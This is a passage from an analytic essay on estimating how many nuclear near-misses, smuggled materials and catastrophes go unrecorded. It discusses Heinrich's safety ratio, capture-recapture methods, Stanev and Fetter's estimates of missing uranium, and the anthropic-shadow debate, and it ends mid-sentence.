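Newer studies have better data, but they don't produce a constant ratio either. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. The law required mines to report certain dangerous events, such as roof falls and explosions, even if nobody was hurt. There were 22,140 incidents without an injury and 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a given year, a ratio of about 33 to one. Adding the non-fatal injuries to the incidents raises the ratio to 256 to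 one.

*Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, a study of seven multinational companies, found that the ratio differed between firms. Only 21% of the reported cases could realistically have killed or seriously injured someone, and those cases tended to have different causes. For example, breakdowns in life-saving rules and programmes were a cause of 42% of them and none of the others. Companies can therefore prevent many small accidents without preventing many deaths. In American workers' compensation data that Manuele cites, claims above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as claims below $2,000.

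### Why a borrowed ratio may not transfer

The chance of disaster depends heavily on the type of incident. Manuele gives the example of a construction worker who steps backwards into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. Heinrich's ratio would give the worker a ten-in-eleven chance of escaping unhurt, which is too high. A false alarm about incoming missiles is also unlike the average factory mishap, but the ratio could make it look either too safe or too dangerous. The seven-company study left out the industrial events most like a catastrophe, fires and explosions that killed several people, because the researchers thought they might distort the findings about single deaths.

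Turchin's argument also treats hidden incidents inconsistently. Factories fail to report near-misses too, as Turchin acknowledges. If workers report only one near-miss in ten, a ratio of 100 reported near-misses per accident means 1,000 actual near-misses per accident. Turchin multiplies the nuclear near-misses by ten to allow for secrecy but leaves the industrial ratio unchanged. If the same correction is applied to both figures, 50 known near-misses imply half a war instead of five.

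The mining data support, within limits, the intuition that more near-misses mean more danger. Yorio and Moore found that each extra incident without an injury raised the odds of a death at the same mine in the following year by 8%, or by 2% after allowing for hours worked and other kinds of incident. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a later analysis of American mining data, also found that less severe incidents can predict deaths, with significant caveats. But those researchers could compare thousands of mines, hundreds of which had deaths, while a forecaster of nuclear war has only one world to study and no accidental nuclear war from which to estimate the ratio of near-misses to wars.

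## Can the number of hidden incidents be estimated?

A count of known near-misses cannot by itself show how many are hidden. If incidents happen at random at a rate of λ a year, and the public learns of each one with probability d, then known incidents appear at a rate of λd. The ten incidents on Wildeford's list, spread over 77 years, give a λd of about 0.13 a year. We would expect that rate if 0.13 incidents happened a year and all of them became public, or if 1.3 happened a year and nine in ten stayed secret.

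A longer record would not distinguish these cases. If incidents follow a Poisson process, the known ones do too, and their average number, year-to-year variation and spacing are the same in both cases. Another century of data would make the estimate of λd more precise but leave d as uncertain as before.

Forecasters therefore need other evidence about d. They can check a list against a known total, borrow a rate from another field, or measure how much two lists overlap. Under some conditions, they can also use the variation from year to year. If none of these methods works, they can report how their estimate changes with d.

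### Checking a list against a known total

The most direct way to measure d is to take a known number of incidents and see what share became public. A National Academies review of ways to count unauthorised crossings of the American border describes a similar test, called red teaming, in which recruits try to cross. The share who get caught is an estimate of the chance that any one crosser is caught. Nobody would stage nuclear near-misses for such a test, but a complete internal log could serve the same purpose. Historians could take a few years of the log and count how many of the serious incidents were already public.

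Records of the American missile display conferences look like such a log, although somebody would still have to decide which conferences were serious. According to *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms*, every conference in 1979 and 1980 began with a real physical signal, and false messages from computers and communications equipment were additional to these conferences. A count of conferences could therefore miss the kind of fault that caused the June 1980 alarm.

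Nuclear weapons accidents give a rough estimate of how often the public learned about incidents promptly. The Pentagon's official list contains 32 accidents, and for 14 of them (44%) it admitted at the time that nuclear weapons were involved. This percentage is probably too high, because the list includes only accidents that eventually became public. It omits some others, and adding any that the Pentagon kept quiet about would lower the percentage.

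### The two-list estimate

Capture–recapture is a way to estimate an unknown total. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A later catch of 50 fish includes 10 marked ones. If the second catch is a fair sample, a fifth of the fish in the lake are marked, so there are about 500. The National Academies review traces the method back to at least the 19th century. Researchers have since used it, with lists of names in place of catches, to count homeless people and to correct censuses that undercounted minorities.

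Suppose there are N incidents in total. One list has n₁ of them, another has n₂, and m incidents are on both. If being on one list has no effect on the chance of being on the other, the first list should contain the same share of the second list's incidents as it does of all incidents:

m / n₂ = n₁ / N, so N = n₁n₂ / m

The fraction m/n₂ is an estimate of d for the first list. The method avoids the λd problem by using the second list in place of the known total.

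The formula gives an infinite answer if the lists have nothing in common, and it is unreliable for short lists. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which estimated the number of infections from two databases, uses a version better suited to small numbers:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

The same study gives four conditions for a sound estimate. The population must be clearly defined, researchers must be able to match entries reliably between the two lists, neither list can depend on the other, and every case must have the same chance of being on a given list.

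If cases on one list are especially likely to be on the other, the overlap is too large and the estimate of N is too low. This can happen because one compiler copied from the other, or because some cases are easier to find. If the second compiler looks for cases the first missed, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high.

With only two lists, we cannot tell whether, or how much, they depend on each other. Two lists yield three counts: the cases on the first list only, on the second only, and on both. All three are needed to estimate the three existing unknowns, which are the total number of cases (N) and the share of them that each list covers.

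### How many people were in the twin towers?

Nobody knows exactly how many people were in the World Trade Center towers when the first plane hit on 11 September 2001. Murphy (2009), in *Estimating the World Trade Center tower population on September 11, 2001*, estimated the number using capture–recapture. The available lists identified 8,965 survivors and 2,152 people who had died. Based on the overlap between lists, an estimated 4,435 more survivors were on none of them, which brings the total to 15,552 people (95% confidence interval 15,216 to 15,897). On this estimate, the lists included about two thirds of the survivors.

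The interval is narrow, but other methods give quite different answers. Murphy, Brackbill and colleagues (2007), in *Measuring and maximizing coverage in the World Trade Center Health Registry*, mention an estimate of 14,154 from turnstile counts and one of 17,400 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which interviewed a sample of survivors. Their own estimate, based on employee numbers that businesses reported, was 24,015. All three are outside Murphy's interval, which allows for chance variation in who got onto the lists but not for mistakes in the model.

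Murphy and colleagues had also tried capture–recapture in 2007, on the occupants of all the damaged buildings. They compared the people on employers' lists with those who had come forward on their own, but decided the assumptions were too weak to justify publishing the result. Some employers had sent staff messages encouraging them to register or handed out registration kits, while others had done very little, so being on an employer's list probably affected a person's chance of coming forward.

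Bhuyan and Chatterjee (2024), in *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data*, analysed three lists of tower survivors with a model that allows for dependence between lists. The lists came from people who identified themselves, businesses, and the Port Authority's security badge records. They estimated that 13,919 people were in the towers, with an interval of 13,733 to 14,112, which does not overlap with Murphy's.

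The direction of the difference is odd, because Bhuyan and Chatterjee found that people on one list were more likely to be on another, and correcting for that should normally raise an estimate. One possible explanation is that 13,919 is an estimate of survivors only, since the lists contained only survivors. It would then be fairly close to Murphy's figure for survivors alone, which is 13,400.

### Two lists of nuclear close calls

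The lists of close calls by Lewis and colleagues, published by Chatham House, and by Wildeford are long enough to try the method on. Lewis and colleagues list 13 cases, but three are from the Cuban missile crisis, which Wildeford counts as one case. Merging those three leaves 11 cases to compare with Wildeford's ten.

Four incidents are definitely on both lists: the Cuban missile crisis, Petrov's false alarm, Able Archer, and the Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995. Wildeford's six American cases probably also include two more from the Chatham House list, the failed computer chip of June 1980 and a false alarm in November 1979, when the American warning centre mistook an exercise tape for a real attack. The overlap is therefore four or, more likely, six.

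Some of the Chatham House cases also fall outside Wildeford's definition of an accidental incident. The last row of the table leaves out the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, the two crises between India and Pakistan, and the failed 1991 Soviet coup.

| Comparison | Cases on each list | On both | Different cases known | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite matches only | 11 and 10 | 4 | 17 | 25 |
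| With two probable matches | 11 and 10 | 6 | 15 | 18 |
| With probable matches, accidental cases only | 7 and 10 | 6 | 11 | 12 |

The last row is the closest to a like-for-like comparison, and it implies that historians have missed only about one accidental incident worldwide since 1945. That is very hard to believe, because China, France and North Korea have no cases on either list.

The estimates are too low partly because the two lists share sources. Lewis and colleagues cite Sagan's and Schlosser's books and an earlier collection of 20 mishaps. Sagan was probably the first to identify two of Wildeford's cases, a power outage and an incident known as "Missiles over Georgia". An incident that Sagan found had a good chance of getting onto both lists, and one that he missed may be on neither.

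Those two cases also show an error in the other direction. Neither is on the Chatham House list, although Lewis and colleagues cite Sagan's book, so they may well have known about both and decided to leave them out. Capture–recapture treats every such decision as a failure to find the incident, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

Sealed files are a bigger problem. Suppose there were 100 incidents, and the files on 80 of them are closed to everyone. Two researchers, working independently, each find ten of the other 20, with five in common. The basic formula gives 10 × 10 / 5, or 20, which is the correct number of incidents with open files but leaves out the 80 with sealed files. Adding more lists doesn't help if they draw on the same open files.

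The lists of weapons accidents provide an example of this failure. Maggelet and Oskins built their list of about 66 accidents by adding to the Pentagon's 32, so all 32 are on both. The formula gives 66 × 32 / 32, or 66, which would mean no accidents are hidden, but the Lakenheath fire of 1961 is on neither list.

A forecaster can correct for dependence between the lists by guessing how strong it is. If the lists are independent, the number of incidents on neither is (n₁ − m)(n₂ − m)/m. With 11 incidents on one list, 10 on the other and six on both, that is 5 × 4 / 6, or about three. If the odds of being on Wildeford's list are ten times higher for incidents on the Chatham House list than for other incidents, the number on neither list is also ten times higher, or about 33. If the odds are fifty times higher, it is about 170. The arithmetic is correct, but the odds ratio is as unknown as the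 number of incidents it is used to estimate.

With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate some of the dependence between them from the data, if the lists overlap enough. *Evaluating tools for capture-recapture model selection* (Wesson et al., 2022) found that a standard method of choosing between models gave accurate results except when some of the overlaps were very small or zero. It recommends running several models and comparing the answers. Overlaps among lists of nuclear incidents would be small enough to make the standard method inaccurate.

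Archives from opposing sides would make better lists. American intelligence files and Warsaw Pact military files on the same alerts are much closer to independent than two books that cite Sagan, although spies passed some information between the sides. Historians could count how many Soviet alerts in the Eastern files also appear in the American ones. This comparison would work only for incidents that the other side had some chance of noticing. A false alarm that officers dismissed inside a bunker might leave no trace in the other side's files.

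### Stolen uranium and plutonium

The closest application of these methods to concealed nuclear events concerns smuggling. Between 1992 and 2015, authorities made 21 publicly reported seizures of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, the materials needed for a nuclear weapon. They seized 19.72 kg in total, nearly all of it uranium. In *Estimating the Amount of Nuclear Weapon-usable Material Outside Government Control* (2017), Stanev and Fetter tried to estimate how much more was still missing.

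Government accounts cannot be used to estimate the number of hidden incidents. The United States estimates that it produced or acquired 111,700 kg of plutonium, but it can account for only about 109,300 kg. Most or all of the gap is probably due to errors in estimating production and waste. But it is more than a hundred times larger than all the seizures put together, so a theft of a few kilograms could not be detected from the accounts.

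Stanev and Fetter faced the same problem as a forecaster of near-misses. The average number of seizures a year equals the number of smuggling attempts multiplied by the chance of catching each one, so they couldn't determine either figure from seizures alone. They tried several ways to overcome this.

They began by assuming complete ignorance, so that any recovery rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. If we round the seizures to 20 kg, the probability that less than X kg is still missing is then X/(X + 20). There is an even chance that less than 20 kg is missing and a 75% chance that it is less than 60 kg. (The paper gives a 90% chance of less than 120 kg, but its formula gives 180 kg.)

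They then used recovery rates from other black markets, where researchers can estimate the total trade. For drugs, they compared seizures with consumption, which researchers work out from surveys, treatment records and arrests. For ivory, they used estimates of how many elephants poachers had killed.

| Black market | Share that authorities recovered |
|---|---|
| Heroin, United States | 6–16% |
| Methamphetamine, United States | 8–21% |
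| Marijuana, United States | 21–35% |
| Cocaine, United States | 24–43% |
| African elephant ivory | 4–19% |
| Guns bought for trafficking from the United States to Mexico | 9–35% |
| Stolen fine art | 6–20% |

Stolen art may be the best comparison. Like nuclear material, it is small, portable and usually well guarded, and thieves struggle to find genuine buyers. Stanev and Fetter used probability distributions that put most of the weight on recovery rates between roughly 6% and 45%. These give an even chance that the missing amount is less than 65 to 95 kg, and a 90% chance that it is less than 180 to 320 kg. Changing the assumed recovery rate more than tripled the middle estimate, without any new evidence about nuclear material.

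### Using the variation from year to year

Stanev and Fetter's next method relied on how much the number of seizures varied. Suppose smugglers make exactly the same number of attempts every year. If the police catch nearly all of them, the number of seizures will hardly change. If the police catch only a few, luck matters more and the number will vary more. For N attempts a year and a probability q of catching each one, the average is Nq and the variance, a measure of spread, is Nq(1 − q). Dividing one by the other gives

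q = 1 − variance / average

Seizures of weapon-usable material were too few to estimate q, so Stanev and Fetter used seizures of all radioactive materials around the Black Sea from 1991 to 2012. The average was 6.0 a year and the variance was 8.1, which gives a q of −35%. A probability cannot be negative, so the simple model doesn't fit the data. The negative result is mainly due to 1994, which had 15 seizures. Without that year, the average is 5.6, the variance is 4.3, and q is about 24%.

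Leaving out 1994, the busiest year, understates how much seizures varied and so makes the estimate of q too high. Stanev and Fetter therefore put 1994 back, grouped the years into random pairs, and added a correction factor for the extra variability. This lowered their estimate of q to about 15%. They were 75% confident that q was no higher than about 20%, but the method could not provide a lower limit.

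The correction seems circular because its factor is calculated from the ratio of the variance to the average, which is also the method's only evidence about q. If the same ratio goes into both steps of the formulas as printed, it cancels out and q is zero. The 15% figure may therefore depend on small details of the calculation.

The method is even less suitable for near-misses, because it needs the true number of incidents to be the same every year. Stanev and Fetter acknowledge in a note that letting the number of attempts vary at random, as in a Poisson process, would be more realistic but would invalidate their variance formula. If incidents follow a Poisson process, the variance in the number of known incidents equals the average number whether d is 90% or 1%.

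### One assumed recapture

Stanev and Fetter treated two seizures of uranium as a capture and a recapture if the material came from the same source, because police don't mark seized uranium and release it. They assumed there was one such pair, a seizure in Bulgaria in 1999 and another in Paris in 2001.

With one recapture, Stanev and Fetter estimated that there were about 105 items in total, of which authorities had seized a fifth. The standard deviation was about 70, so the true number could easily be half or one and a half times as large. The result also depends on that single match, since a second would lower the estimate to about 71 items and raise the recovery rate to around 30%. They name other possible matches, among seizures in Georgia and in the Czech Republic, but could not be certain the materials were connected. Any link they missed would make their estimate too high.

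Together, these methods give a range of 40 to 110 kg for the missing material, with a best estimate of 80 kg. The methods agree fairly well, but their agreement supports the estimate less than it seems to, because each method involved a choice that could have changed the answer considerably. Stanev and Fetter themselves call the assumptions "highly questionable".

### Shipments larger than any on record

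The estimate of 80 kg assumes that the missing items weigh the same on average as the seized ones, about 0.95 kg. No seizure on the list was larger than 5 kg, but larger shipments may exist. Stanev and Fetter allowed for them with a formula that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed to estimate the chance of seeing something new.

If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds and five species appeared only once, the Good–Turing formula puts the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species at about 5/100. This is because when many species have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared yet.

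Stanev and Fetter sorted the seizures into groups one kilogram wide and treated each group as a species. They estimated a 9.5% chance that an item would weigh more than 5 kg, which matches two of the 21 seizures being the only ones in their groups. A simple curve fitted to the known seizures had put that chance at 0.2%. They then adjusted the curve to match the higher figure, which raised the average weight from 0.95 to 2.13 kg and the best estimate of the missing material from 80 to 180 kg, with a range of 90 to 250 kg. The International Atomic Energy Agency considers 25 kg of highly enriched uranium enough for a first nuclear weapon, so 250 kg would be enough for ten.

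The width of the groups is arbitrary, and a different width could give a different answer. The formula also estimates only the chance that an item is of a new kind. The assumption about how heavy that item would be comes from the shape of the curve.

A disputed case provides a partial test. In 1998 Russian security services reported catching employees of a nuclear facility in Chelyabinsk trying to divert 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium. Stanev and Fetter left the case off their main list because nobody had definitively confirmed it. The reported amount is more than three times the largest on the list, and including it would nearly double the total seized.

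| Best estimate of missing material | Without the Chelyabinsk case | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Good–Turing correction | 80 kg | 160 kg |
| After the correction | 180 kg | 230 kg |

The estimated recovery rate hardly changes, because the case adds only one seizure to 21. The uncorrected estimate doubles, but the corrected one rises by just over a quarter because it already included an allowance for large shipments that nobody had seen. This is a good reason to make a similar allowance for near-misses, since the worst incidents can account for most of the risk.

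The recovery rates are harder to transfer. If the public knew about 15% to 20% of near-misses, Wildeford's ten would imply a total of about 50 to 67. But police can announce a seizure of smuggled uranium as a success, while a government that reveals a near-miss has to admit a failure. On the other hand, people can still request files on a near-miss decades later. Because of these differences, d could be higher or lower for near-misses than for smuggling, so the smuggling figures are only an example of what it might be.

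### Reporting a range

A forecaster without a good estimate of d can still show how the incident rate, λ, depends on it. The next table does this for Wildeford's ten incidents. The last column gives a 95% interval for λ at each value of d, to allow for chance variation in the count.

| Assumed d | Expected total since 1945 | λ a year | 95% interval for λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0.13 | 0.06–0.24 |
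| 50% | 20 | 0.26 | 0.12–0.48 |
| 25% | 40 | 0.52 | 0.25–0.96 |
| 10% | 100 | 1.3 | 0.6–2.4 |

Each interval spans a factor of about four, but λ is ten times larger in the bottom row than in the top, so uncertainty about d matters more than the small number of incidents. A forecaster who reported only the top row's interval would greatly overstate the precision of the estimate.

The known count sets a minimum for the total, as long as the incidents on the list were near-misses. The list cannot set a maximum, but other records sometimes can. For example, there were fewer than 100 potentially threatening display conferences a year in 1979 and 1980, so there must have been fewer than 100 serious American false alarms from real sensor signals in each of those years. This limit is far too loose for a forecast, but it rules out the largest guesses.

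Forecasters who want a single number should calculate the total for each value of d, the share of incidents that become known, and then average the totals, instead of averaging d first. Suppose ten incidents are known and d is equally likely to be 10%, 50% or 90%. The average d is 50%, which gives a total of 20. But the totals for the three values are 100, 20 and about 11, and their average is about 44. Most of that comes from the lowest value of d, so the forecaster should explain why the range stops at 10% and not at 5%.

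The range should also account separately for delayed release and permanent secrecy. The earlier correction for late release assumed that every incident eventually becomes public. With an average delay of 25 years, it implied that 39% of incidents from 1995 to 2022 were public by 2022. If half of all incidents never become public, the figure is closer to 20%.

A single d for the whole world can hide large differences between countries. Bhuyan and Chatterjee's medical example is amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, among American military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. Researchers had confirmed 107 cases, and the model's estimate of the true total was 131. But the lists had missed a larger share of cases among people who had deployed to the Gulf. Correcting for this raised the yearly rate from 0.57 to 0.76 per 100,000 for those who deployed, and only from 0.38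 to 0.44 for those who did not. The original figures therefore understated how much more common the disease was among those who deployed.

For nuclear near-misses, the American and Russian records need separate values of d. Dividing by d cannot correct China's record, because zero known incidents divided by any d is still zero. A forecaster has to estimate China's rate another way, perhaps by adjusting the American rate for the size of China's arsenal and how quickly it can be launched, and should label the result as an assumption.

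Working out how low d would have to be to change a decision is often easier than estimating d exactly. Suppose a government would pay for a new warning system if serious incidents happened more than once every two years, so that λ was above 0.5. With λd at 0.13, λ is above 0.5 if d is below 26%. Officials then only need to judge whether the public knows about more or less than a quarter of serious incidents, and an internal log covering even a few years might be enough for that.

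## Does our own survival hide past catastrophes?

Better archives could in principle reveal any near-miss that a government has hidden, but not an omnicidal event (one that permanently ends life, or all observers, on Earth), because nobody would be left to read the archives.

Several scientists and philosophers have used the anthropic-shadow argument to conclude that the record makes these catastrophes look rarer than they are. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that our survival is evidence of low risk, and that this evidence cancels the supposed bias. Thomas seems to be right about estimates of the Earth's own risk, unless we reason about observers in a way that few people, if any, defend.

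### A lucky planet

Fears that a particle collider at the Brookhaven laboratory in New York State might destroy the Earth led physicists to publish a report on the danger in 2000. One imagined disaster was vacuum decay, in which empty space falls into a lower energy state and the change spreads outward at the speed of light. The physicists reassured readers that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, far more often than the collider would.

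Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that this reassurance works only if natural catastrophes of this kind are rare. Life on Earth has lasted nearly four billion years, but that does not show they are rare, because observers can exist only on planets that have escaped destruction so far. They argued that our survival does not even rule out a universe in which vacuum decay typically sterilises a region every 10,000 years (1,000 years in a shorter version of the paper in *Nature*). In that case we would have been very lucky, and could expect the luck to end soon.

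Some evidence does not depend on our own survival. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in the past 4.6 billion years, although we could have existed without most of them. Astronomers can also see stars about ten billion years old. These observations limit how often most of the imagined disasters can happen, but they don't limit vacuum decay, because its destruction would reach us at the same moment as any light warning of it.

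For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the big bang. If sterilising events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before destruction reached their part of space. They took an existing estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date t and multiplied it by exp(−t/τ), where τ is the average time between sterilising events. This gives the range of formation dates that observers should expect to find. The result doesn't depend on how long observers take to evolve, which is unknown.

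If the average time between sterilising events on a habitable planet were less than 2.5 billion years, the chance of a formation date as late as the Earth's would be under 5%. If that time were less than 1.1 billion years, the chance would be under 0.1%. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that a habitable planet faces at most about one sterilising event per billion years. Because natural collisions are at least a thousand times as common as those in colliders, the risk from colliders is at most one in a trillion a year. The bound does not cover dangers that arise only from human technology, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases.

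### The factor of 5.5

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) put the supposed bias into a formula. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) developed the argument and concluded that estimates based on observed frequencies "systematically" understate the risk of catastrophes that leave no observers.

Suppose that over some period, such as a million years, there was a chance P of a supervolcanic eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Suppose also that humans had a chance Q of surviving it. (P plays the part of the incident rate λ, and 1 − Q that of the escalation probability.) People can be alive at the end of the period in two ways. Either no eruption happened, which has probability 1 − P, or one happened and they survived it, which has probability PQ. Among the histories that leave anybody alive, the share that include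 an eruption is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This share is smaller than P whenever some eruptions are fatal. Dividing P by it gives the factor by which survivors would underestimate the risk if they took the share at face value:

P ÷ [PQ / (1 − P + PQ)] = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, the share is 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. The true chance, 0.5, is 5.5 times as large.

The factor grows as the event becomes deadlier. With P still at 0.5, it is 1.5 if humans have an even chance of surviving an eruption, and 50.5 if they have one chance in a hundred. If nobody could survive, Q is zero and the factor is infinite. The 2010 paper therefore concludes that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to extinguish humanity.

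The algebra correctly shows what survivors will typically find in their past for a given value of P. But survivors already know their past and want to infer P from it.

### The time that observers need

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, considered the possibility of bias and found that it was probably small. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction from natural causes is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is exp(−μt). A rate of one in 14,000 a year would make our 200,000 years about a million times less likely than a negligible rate would, so they treat it as a near-certain upper limit. If they rule out only rates that make our survival at least ten times less likely, the limit is one in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago,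 lowers that to one in 870,000.

But a species may need a long time to develop before it can date fossils and estimate its own extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call the ability to do this "observerhood". If reaching observerhood takes most of 200,000 years, every species that reaches it will have a long history of survival, even if nearly all similar species died out on the way. The researchers therefore recalculated the likelihood of each extinction rate, conditional on humans having survived long enough to become observers.

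The size of this correction depends on how species become observers. In the simplest of the four models, a species has the same chance of becoming observers every year. Even if this would normally take billions of years, the upper limit on the extinction rate rises only from one in 14,000 to one in 12,000, because when extinction is frequent, the few species that become observers mostly do so early. Suppose a species typically lasts 1,000 years and would normally take a million to become observers. Those that succeed will take about 1,000 years on average, so their past will be much shorter than ours.

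The correction becomes severe only if early observers are almost impossible. If observers always took exactly 195,000 years to appear, only the last 5,000 of our 200,000 years would count as evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such fixed timing implausible. If extinction came every 10,000 years on average, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be exp(−20), or about one in 500 million (the paper gives one in 200 million). They argue that anyone who accepts such extreme luck should also accept a similar chance that science develops unusually early. The archaeological record shows that the timing varied, since some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

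They also checked their limits against records that would exist whether or not humans had survived. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is about 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well below the limit of one in 14,000 a year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Most other great apes show no sign of a population collapse around the time of the Toba eruption, which makes it less likely that humans survived it only by luck.

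### Thomas's supervolcano

Thomas simplifies the problem to a planet with one inhabitant, or Earthling, in each generation. Before each generation there is a chance P of a supervolcanic eruption, and life has a chance Q of surviving each eruption. Jack is the nth Earthling, where n is large. He knows Q, and he knows from the rocks how often eruptions have happened. If there was an eruption before one generation in eleven, should he think that P is about 1/11, or much higher?

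Thomas says he should think it is about 1/11. To see why, suppose there are 20,000 planets like Jack's, half with P = 1/2 and half with P = 1/11, all with Q = 0.1. The table shows how many planets we would expect to find after eleven generations.

| | Planets with P = 1/2 | Planets with P = 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Still inhabited after eleven generations | 14 | 3,910 |
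| Still inhabited, with exactly one eruption in the record | 5 | 386 |

The left-hand column shows the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Planets with P = 1/2 should average 5.5 eruptions in eleven generations, but the 14 that are still inhabited average only one. Inhabitants who estimated P from the observed frequency would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

The bottom row is closer to Jack's position. On 391 planets, the inhabitants find exactly one eruption in eleven generations. P is 1/11 on 386 of these planets, so an inhabitant who assumes that P matches the observed frequency will almost always be right. The inhabitants of the dangerous planets are badly wrong, but there are hardly any of them because dangerous planets seldom stay inhabited.

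Survivors on planets with a given P see fewer eruptions than P would suggest. But if we instead group planets by the frequency their survivors observe, P is probably close to that frequency.

### How the factor cancels

Jack knows that life survived eleven generations and that there was one eruption. Survival is about 280 times as likely if P is 1/11 as it is if P is 1/2. Given survival, however, a single eruption is 3.9 times as likely if P is 1/2, which favours the higher value. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour the lower value by 280/3.9, or about 72 to one.

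The anthropic-shadow argument uses only the single eruption as evidence. If we take survival for granted, the value of P that best explains one eruption in eleven generations is 1/2. But survival is also evidence, because it is more likely when P is lower. Including it lowers the best-fitting value to 1/11, which eliminates the factor of 5.5.

Thomas compares this mistake to base-rate neglect, a common error in reading medical tests. A negative test is strong evidence that a patient is healthy, but a patient who was very likely to be ill beforehand may still be ill. Similarly, for survivors, the eruption record can be strong evidence for a high P, but their survival had already made a high P very unlikely.

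The result also applies when every eruption is fatal. Jack then knows that there have been no eruptions, and Thomas thinks Jack should be confident that P is close to zero. An estimate of exactly zero would almost certainly be too low, but so would an estimate of zero for the chance of heads on a coin that had landed tails a thousand times in a row. We can avoid that error in both cases by using the rule of succession, or any reasonable starting opinion about the probability, without having to account for observers.

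Will Howard objected to Thomas's paper by turning the anthropic shadow into a game. He was replying to a forum post by Rose (2024), also called *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, that shared the paper for discussion. In the game, a player repeatedly draws a ball from a jar and puts it back, and a red ball ends the game in "extinction". After an unknown number of rounds, the player must either draw once more or accept a fixed 10% chance of extinction. Everyone who gets this far has seen only green balls, so they will all think that red balls are rare and draw again, even if a fifth of the balls in the jar are red.

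Howard initially thought this proved that survivors should distrust their own records. Howard then simulated the game, found that learning from the green balls was the best strategy, and withdrew the objection. Players with dangerous jars choose badly, but few of them reach the decision.

### When survivors really are a biased sample

Survivorship bias is a real problem in other settings. Thomas gives the example of David, who wants to know whether a Mediterranean diet is good for the heart. He finds ten people aged 100 who follow the diet, and none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence for the diet, because he selected people who had already reached 100 and would probably have found some even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be good evidence for it.

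Statistical work on survivors deals with samples chosen because they lasted, such as a group of centenarians. *Likelihood-based inference for birth-death processes with composite birth mechanisms* (2026) simulates the spread of an infection and analyses only the outbreaks that last until the end of the study. The usual estimates are then wrong unless the analyst corrects for this selection, even if they can observe how every infection came about. The correction is appropriate because somebody chose the outbreaks for having lasted.

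Proponents of the anthropic shadow often have in mind an analogy whose basic version, Thomas suggests, is a fishing net with six-inch holes. If Sarah catches only large fish with such a net, she learns nothing about the number of small fish in the pond. But suppose she knows the net was designed to catch every fish there. The large holes are then evidence that there are no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one. So knowing that we could not have observed something is not enough to determine what our evidence shows.

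Like the centenarians, Jack could not have found a fatal eruption in his past. But nobody gave him the records of a planet chosen because it was inhabited. Thomas uses two more characters to argue that Jack's evidence is no different from an ordinary observer's.

### The dog and the Martian

Jacob tosses a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. His dog, Gemma, sometimes barks at heads but never at tails. This time she doesn't bark at all. Heads represents an eruption, and a bark represents a fatal one.

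Gemma's silence would be informative if Jacob had not seen the coin, because it suggests that there were few heads. But he has counted the heads, so the silence tells him nothing more about the coin. In symbols, the chance of k heads in n tosses with no barking is

(number of possible orders) × P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k

The dog affects only the factor Q^k, which is the same for every value of P. The result is therefore most likely when P equals k/n, the observed frequency. The same formula gives the chance that a planet has k eruptions and survives them all.

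A defender of the shadow could answer that Jacob would have been there to hear the dog bark, whereas Jack would not have existed after a fatal eruption. Thomas addresses this difference with Jill, who lives at the same time as Jack but on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She studies the Earth and learns everything Jack knows about its eruptions. A fatal eruption on Earth would not have harmed her, so she could have discovered one. No anthropic shadow affects her evidence, and she should conclude that P is close to the observed frequency.

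Jack and Jill know the same facts about the Earth, and both know that Jack is the nth Earthling and Jill is the nth Martian. The only relevant difference is that Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill". Thomas cannot see how this difference could be evidence about volcanoes. For every value of P, their shared evidence leaves two possibilities, being Jack and being Jill, and it is natural to treat them as equally likely. If they are equally likely, Jack should agree with Jill.

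Thomas points out that Jack, like Jill, can't be certain without looking that there were no fatal eruptions. He has to learn that he lives on Earth, that eruptions there can end all life, and that he is the nth inhabitant, since he might have turned out to be Jill.

### What went wrong in the earlier models

Thomas makes the same criticism of the 2019 calculation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it as given that humans had survived long enough to become observers, then asked what our species' present age adds to the evidence. In the extreme case where becoming observers takes exactly 200,000 years and we have only just done so, our age adds nothing, and the calculation supports every extinction rate equally. But surviving those 200,000 years was itself unlikely if extinction was frequent, so taking that survival as given discards the main evidence about the extinction rate.

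There is a second problem, which is that the model leaves out part of what we know. It assumes that humans become observers at some point before they die out. We know that they have *already* done so. The chance of everything we know is

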